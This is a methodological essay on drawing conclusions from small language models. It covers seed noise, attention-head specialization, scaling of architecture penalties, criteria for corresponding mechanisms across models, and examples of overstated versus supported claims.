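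A noise estimate from another model is still a poor substitute for repeat runs. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) reports the noise for its own design over five seeds, with a mean perplexity of 13.85 and a standard deviation of 0.046. The run from an earlier experiment was the worst of the five, which nobody could have known without the other four.

The wording also has to name the baseline, because the model with a loss of 2.42 already had a split residual stream. In a separate comparison, with a larger vocabulary and less training, splitting the stream raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, or 3.5%. If the two increases multiply, the recommended design has a loss about 6% higher than an ordinary transformer's.

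### More heads or narrower attention?

Kerce and Fox also trained models with 4 to 16 heads per layer at a fixed width. They measured what they call specialization with the formula

S = [sum of (1 − cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)) over all i ≠ j] / [H(H − 1)]

where H is the number of heads per layer, aᵢ is the attention pattern of head i averaged over test texts, and cos is cosine similarity. S is 0 if all heads have the same pattern and 1 if no two heads attend to the same tokens. With three heads, two of them identical and the third completely different, S is 2/3.

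Because S is an average over pairs, it doesn't rise merely because there are more heads. But it does rise when each head attends to fewer tokens, even if the heads have no particular jobs. Suppose each head spreads its attention evenly over k tokens, picked at random from 42. Two such heads have an average similarity of k/42, so S is 1 − k/42. The entropy of each head's attention is ln k, so we can work out k from the entropies in the paper, assuming they use natural logarithms. (The number 42 makes the calculation match the model with 4 heads.)

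| Heads per layer | Loss | Entropy | Measured specialization | Specialization of random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.86 | 3.2 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 2.84 | 2.9 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 2.82 | 2.6 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 12 | 2.81 | 2.3 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 2.80 | 2.1 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Narrower attention alone could therefore produce nearly all of the rise. To show that the heads have more distinct jobs, we would need another kind of test, such as ablating each head and checking which predictions get worse.

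We also can't tell whether attention became narrower because there were more heads or because the heads were smaller. At a width of 512, going from 4 heads to 16 cuts the head dimension from 128 to 32. A smaller head has less room for several roles, so it might attend to fewer kinds of token regardless of the number of heads. Adding heads while keeping their size constant would separate the two explanations.

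### One configuration, two losses

The model with six heads and restricted mixing has a loss of 2.84 in this table but 2.48 in the comparison of mixing methods, although both entries list the same vocabulary size and three passes through the data. The gap of 0.36 is six times the range of the head-count results and more than 100 times the seed noise in the 50-million-parameter model, so it must come from a difference in set-up.

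The paper doesn't explain the gap, and its main text and appendix give conflicting descriptions of the set-up. The model has 23 million parameters, 6 heads and a width of 516 in the main text, but 29 million parameters, 8 heads and a width of 512 in the appendix. The learning rate, vocabulary size and number of passes differ too. Neither width is divisible by all five head counts, so the five models probably didn't all have the same width.

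If the models within each table had the same training, comparisons within a table are still fair, but we shouldn't combine results from different tables. For example, going from 4 to 16 heads lowers the loss by 0.06, and restricting mixing raises it by the same amount. These experiments don't support the conclusion that extra heads would offset the restriction.

### Why one size cannot settle a penalty

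Suppose the loss of a baseline, in excess of the floor, is

1.00·(N/30M)^(−0.08)

and the excess loss of a variant is

1.025·(N/30M)^(−0.09)

where N is the number of parameters. At 30 million parameters, the variant's excess loss is 2.5% higher. The curves cross where (N/30M)^0.01 = 1.025, which is at about 350 million parameters. Beyond that, the variant is better. If its exponent is 0.07 instead, the penalty keeps growing.

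| Variant's exponent | 30M | 300M | 3B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 2.5% worse | 0.2% worse | 2.1% better | 4.3% better |
| 0.08 | 2.5% worse | 2.5% worse | 2.5% worse | 2.5% worse |
| 0.07 | 2.5% worse | 4.9% worse | 7.3% worse | 9.8% worse |

No experiment at 30 million parameters can distinguish these three variants, however many seeds it uses, but adding one run of each design at 300 million might. The true change in the penalty between the two sizes would be about 2.3 percentage points in either direction. With seed noise of 0.0027 and a known floor, the standard error of that change would be about 0.6 points. With noise of 0.008, it would be 1.8 points, and we would need several seeds.

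The gap in performance between two architectures can change with model size. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures at up to five sizes. One replaces attention with lightweight convolutions, which combine nearby tokens. At the smallest size, its loss was 1% higher than a standard transformer's (2.50 against 2.47). At the largest, it was 17% higher (1.75 against 1.49), and even a transformer with a third as many parameters did better. Another design, the Evolved Transformer, was slightly ahead of the standard transformer at the smallest size and behind at the largest. However, its smallest model had 19 million parameters and the standard one had 16 million, so its lead at that size may come from its extra parameters.

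An advantage found in a small model can also shrink in a larger one. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fastest alternatives to the AdamW optimizer were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion.

Other advantages grow with scale. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, changed a transformer so that it normalizes the residual stream at two points and adds back the output of its early layers. To match the modified model, a standard transformer needed 1.12 times as much compute at the small end of their range and 1.25 times as much at the large end, where compute budgets were 100 times bigger. When they trained the modified model with the standard model's settings,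 its advantage no longer grew. Tuning only the baseline can therefore give the wrong trend, even in a comparison that covers several sizes.

Small models can still help predict which option is better. *DataDecide* (2025) trained models on 25 datasets, with three seeds. The ranking of the datasets at 150 million parameters correctly predicted about 80% of the pairwise comparisons at 1 billion. But these were comparisons of training data, not architectures, and it is easier to predict which of two options is better than to predict by how much.

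### Five ways for two heads to correspond

Before we can generalize a finding about a mechanism, we have to decide what would count as the same mechanism in another model. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a paper concluding that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia 14M are "noun phrase heads". The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the finding can only generalize if we word it in a way that doesn't depend on those numbers.

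Trott proposes five axes along which components of different models might correspond. The table applies them to his own results on previous-token heads.

| Axis | Two heads correspond if they | Evidence for previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Do the same thing | Attention pattern recurs, effect on predictions untested |
| Position | Are in the same layer or at a similar relative depth | Limited regularity |
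| Development | Form at a similar point in training | Strong regularity, at around 2 billion tokens |
| Relation | Interact with other components in the same way | Untested |
| Configuration | Occupy similar regions of weight space | Untested |

Trott considers function the only strictly necessary axis, with the others adding confidence and detail. A claim should therefore specify which axis it is about. For example, "Previous-token heads are consistent across seeds" is true of when the heads form but not of where they form.

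The evidence for development is also weaker than it looks. Trott found an average correlation of 0.99 between the training curves of runs of the same size, and 0.95 for runs of different sizes. But any two curves that stay low and then climb at around the same step will be highly correlated, even if they differ in other ways.

Trott says that induction heads correspond on four of the axes, all except configuration, which he believes nobody has studied. The case for position is doubtful, because the relative position of induction heads varied widely between models in the work he cites, by Olsson and colleagues.

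A claim should also specify the population of models it covers. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. Results from nine seeds of one Pythia model apply to other runs with the same architecture and dataset, not to language models in general. Even within that population, the number of runs limits what we can claim. If a share p of all possible runs has a particular head, the chance that nine random runs all have it is p⁹. This is below 5% unless p is at least 72%, so finding the head in all nine runs supports a claim about "most runs" but not "all runs". Finding it in a single run, when only one was examined, rules out only shares below 5%.

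Researchers can also use a mechanism found in one model to make predictions about others. Gao and colleagues found a head in their weight-sparse model that averages a signal for opening brackets. They predicted that the average would become too weak in a long list, so the model would close the list with too few brackets. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is good evidence that the models share the weakness, but the ordinary models could have it for a different reason.

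### Grading evidence by type of model

Olsson and colleagues claim that induction heads cause some of a model's improvement from context, and make the stronger claim that they cause most of it. They grade the evidence for each claim separately for different types of model.

| Share due to induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
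| Most | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" has a table for each argument that grades the evidence separately for small and large models. The paper describes ablations as its strongest evidence but gives them no grade for large models, because it includes no ablations of large models. The experiment that changes the keys so that one layer is enough to form induction heads gets "medium" for small models and "weak" for large ones. The examples of induction heads that translate or match patterns come from a large model and only make it plausible that induction heads account for most in-context learning.

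Grading this way makes it hard to quote the strong result for small models as if it covered large ones, and it shows which experiment is missing. But the grades are judgements, with no stated rule for combining several arguments into one grade. They also ignore the number of runs. Each model had one run and, apart from the tests with other data, all of them were trained on the same text in the same order. Listing the number of sizes and seeds in each cell would fix this omission.

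### What a single model can prove

A single model is enough to show that something exists. One model with an induction head proves that training can produce induction heads, and the Dual-Stream results show that a small model can work with very limited mixing between heads. A single model can also refute a universal claim. For example, one model with an induction head in its first half would disprove the claim that induction heads always form in the last layer.

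A counterexample has to be sound, and a failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one. For example, if we had relied on Venkatesh's failed search for an induction circuit in Pythia 160M, we would have wrongly rejected the claim that all Pythia models of this size have induction heads.

A result from a single model can contradict a scaling law if it differs from the prediction by more than seed noise and the uncertainty of the fit can explain. Because a scaling law describes how results change with size, one model isn't enough to establish it.

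### Overstated and supported wordings

For mechanisms, these wordings use the noun-phrase example and the results for induction heads and previous-token heads.

| Evidence | Overstated | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 track noun phrases in small language models. | In one trained copy of Pythia 14M, two heads in layer 4 track noun phrases. |
| Several seeds | Previous-token heads form in layer 3. | In nine runs of Pythia 14M, strong attention to the previous token emerged at around step 1,000, usually in layer 3 or 4. |
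| Several sizes | Model size has no effect on when induction heads form. | With one run per size from 13M to 13B, induction heads formed at similar times, to within a factor of about two. |
| Several sizes and seeds | Larger models have better previous-token heads. | In nine runs at each of four sizes of Pythia, the best head's score rose with model size, which may be because larger models have more heads. |

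For new designs, the first row describes the Dual-Stream results, and the other rows use invented ones.

| Evidence | Overstated | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each design | Restricted mixing costs 2.5%. | At under 30M parameters, a model with restricted mixing had a loss 2.5% above that of a split-stream model without the restriction. |
| Several seeds | The cost is 2.5 ± 0.2%. | At 30M parameters, the cost was 2.5 ± 0.2% over five seeds. We didn't test other sizes. |
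| Several sizes | The cost disappears in large models. | With one run of each design per size, the cost fell from 2.5% at 30M to 1% at 300M. Seed noise could explain some of the fall. |
| Several sizes and seeds | Restricted mixing is free above 1B parameters. | With five seeds per size, the cost fell steadily from 30M to 300M, and the fitted law correctly predicted the cost at 1B. We don't know whether it holds for larger models. |
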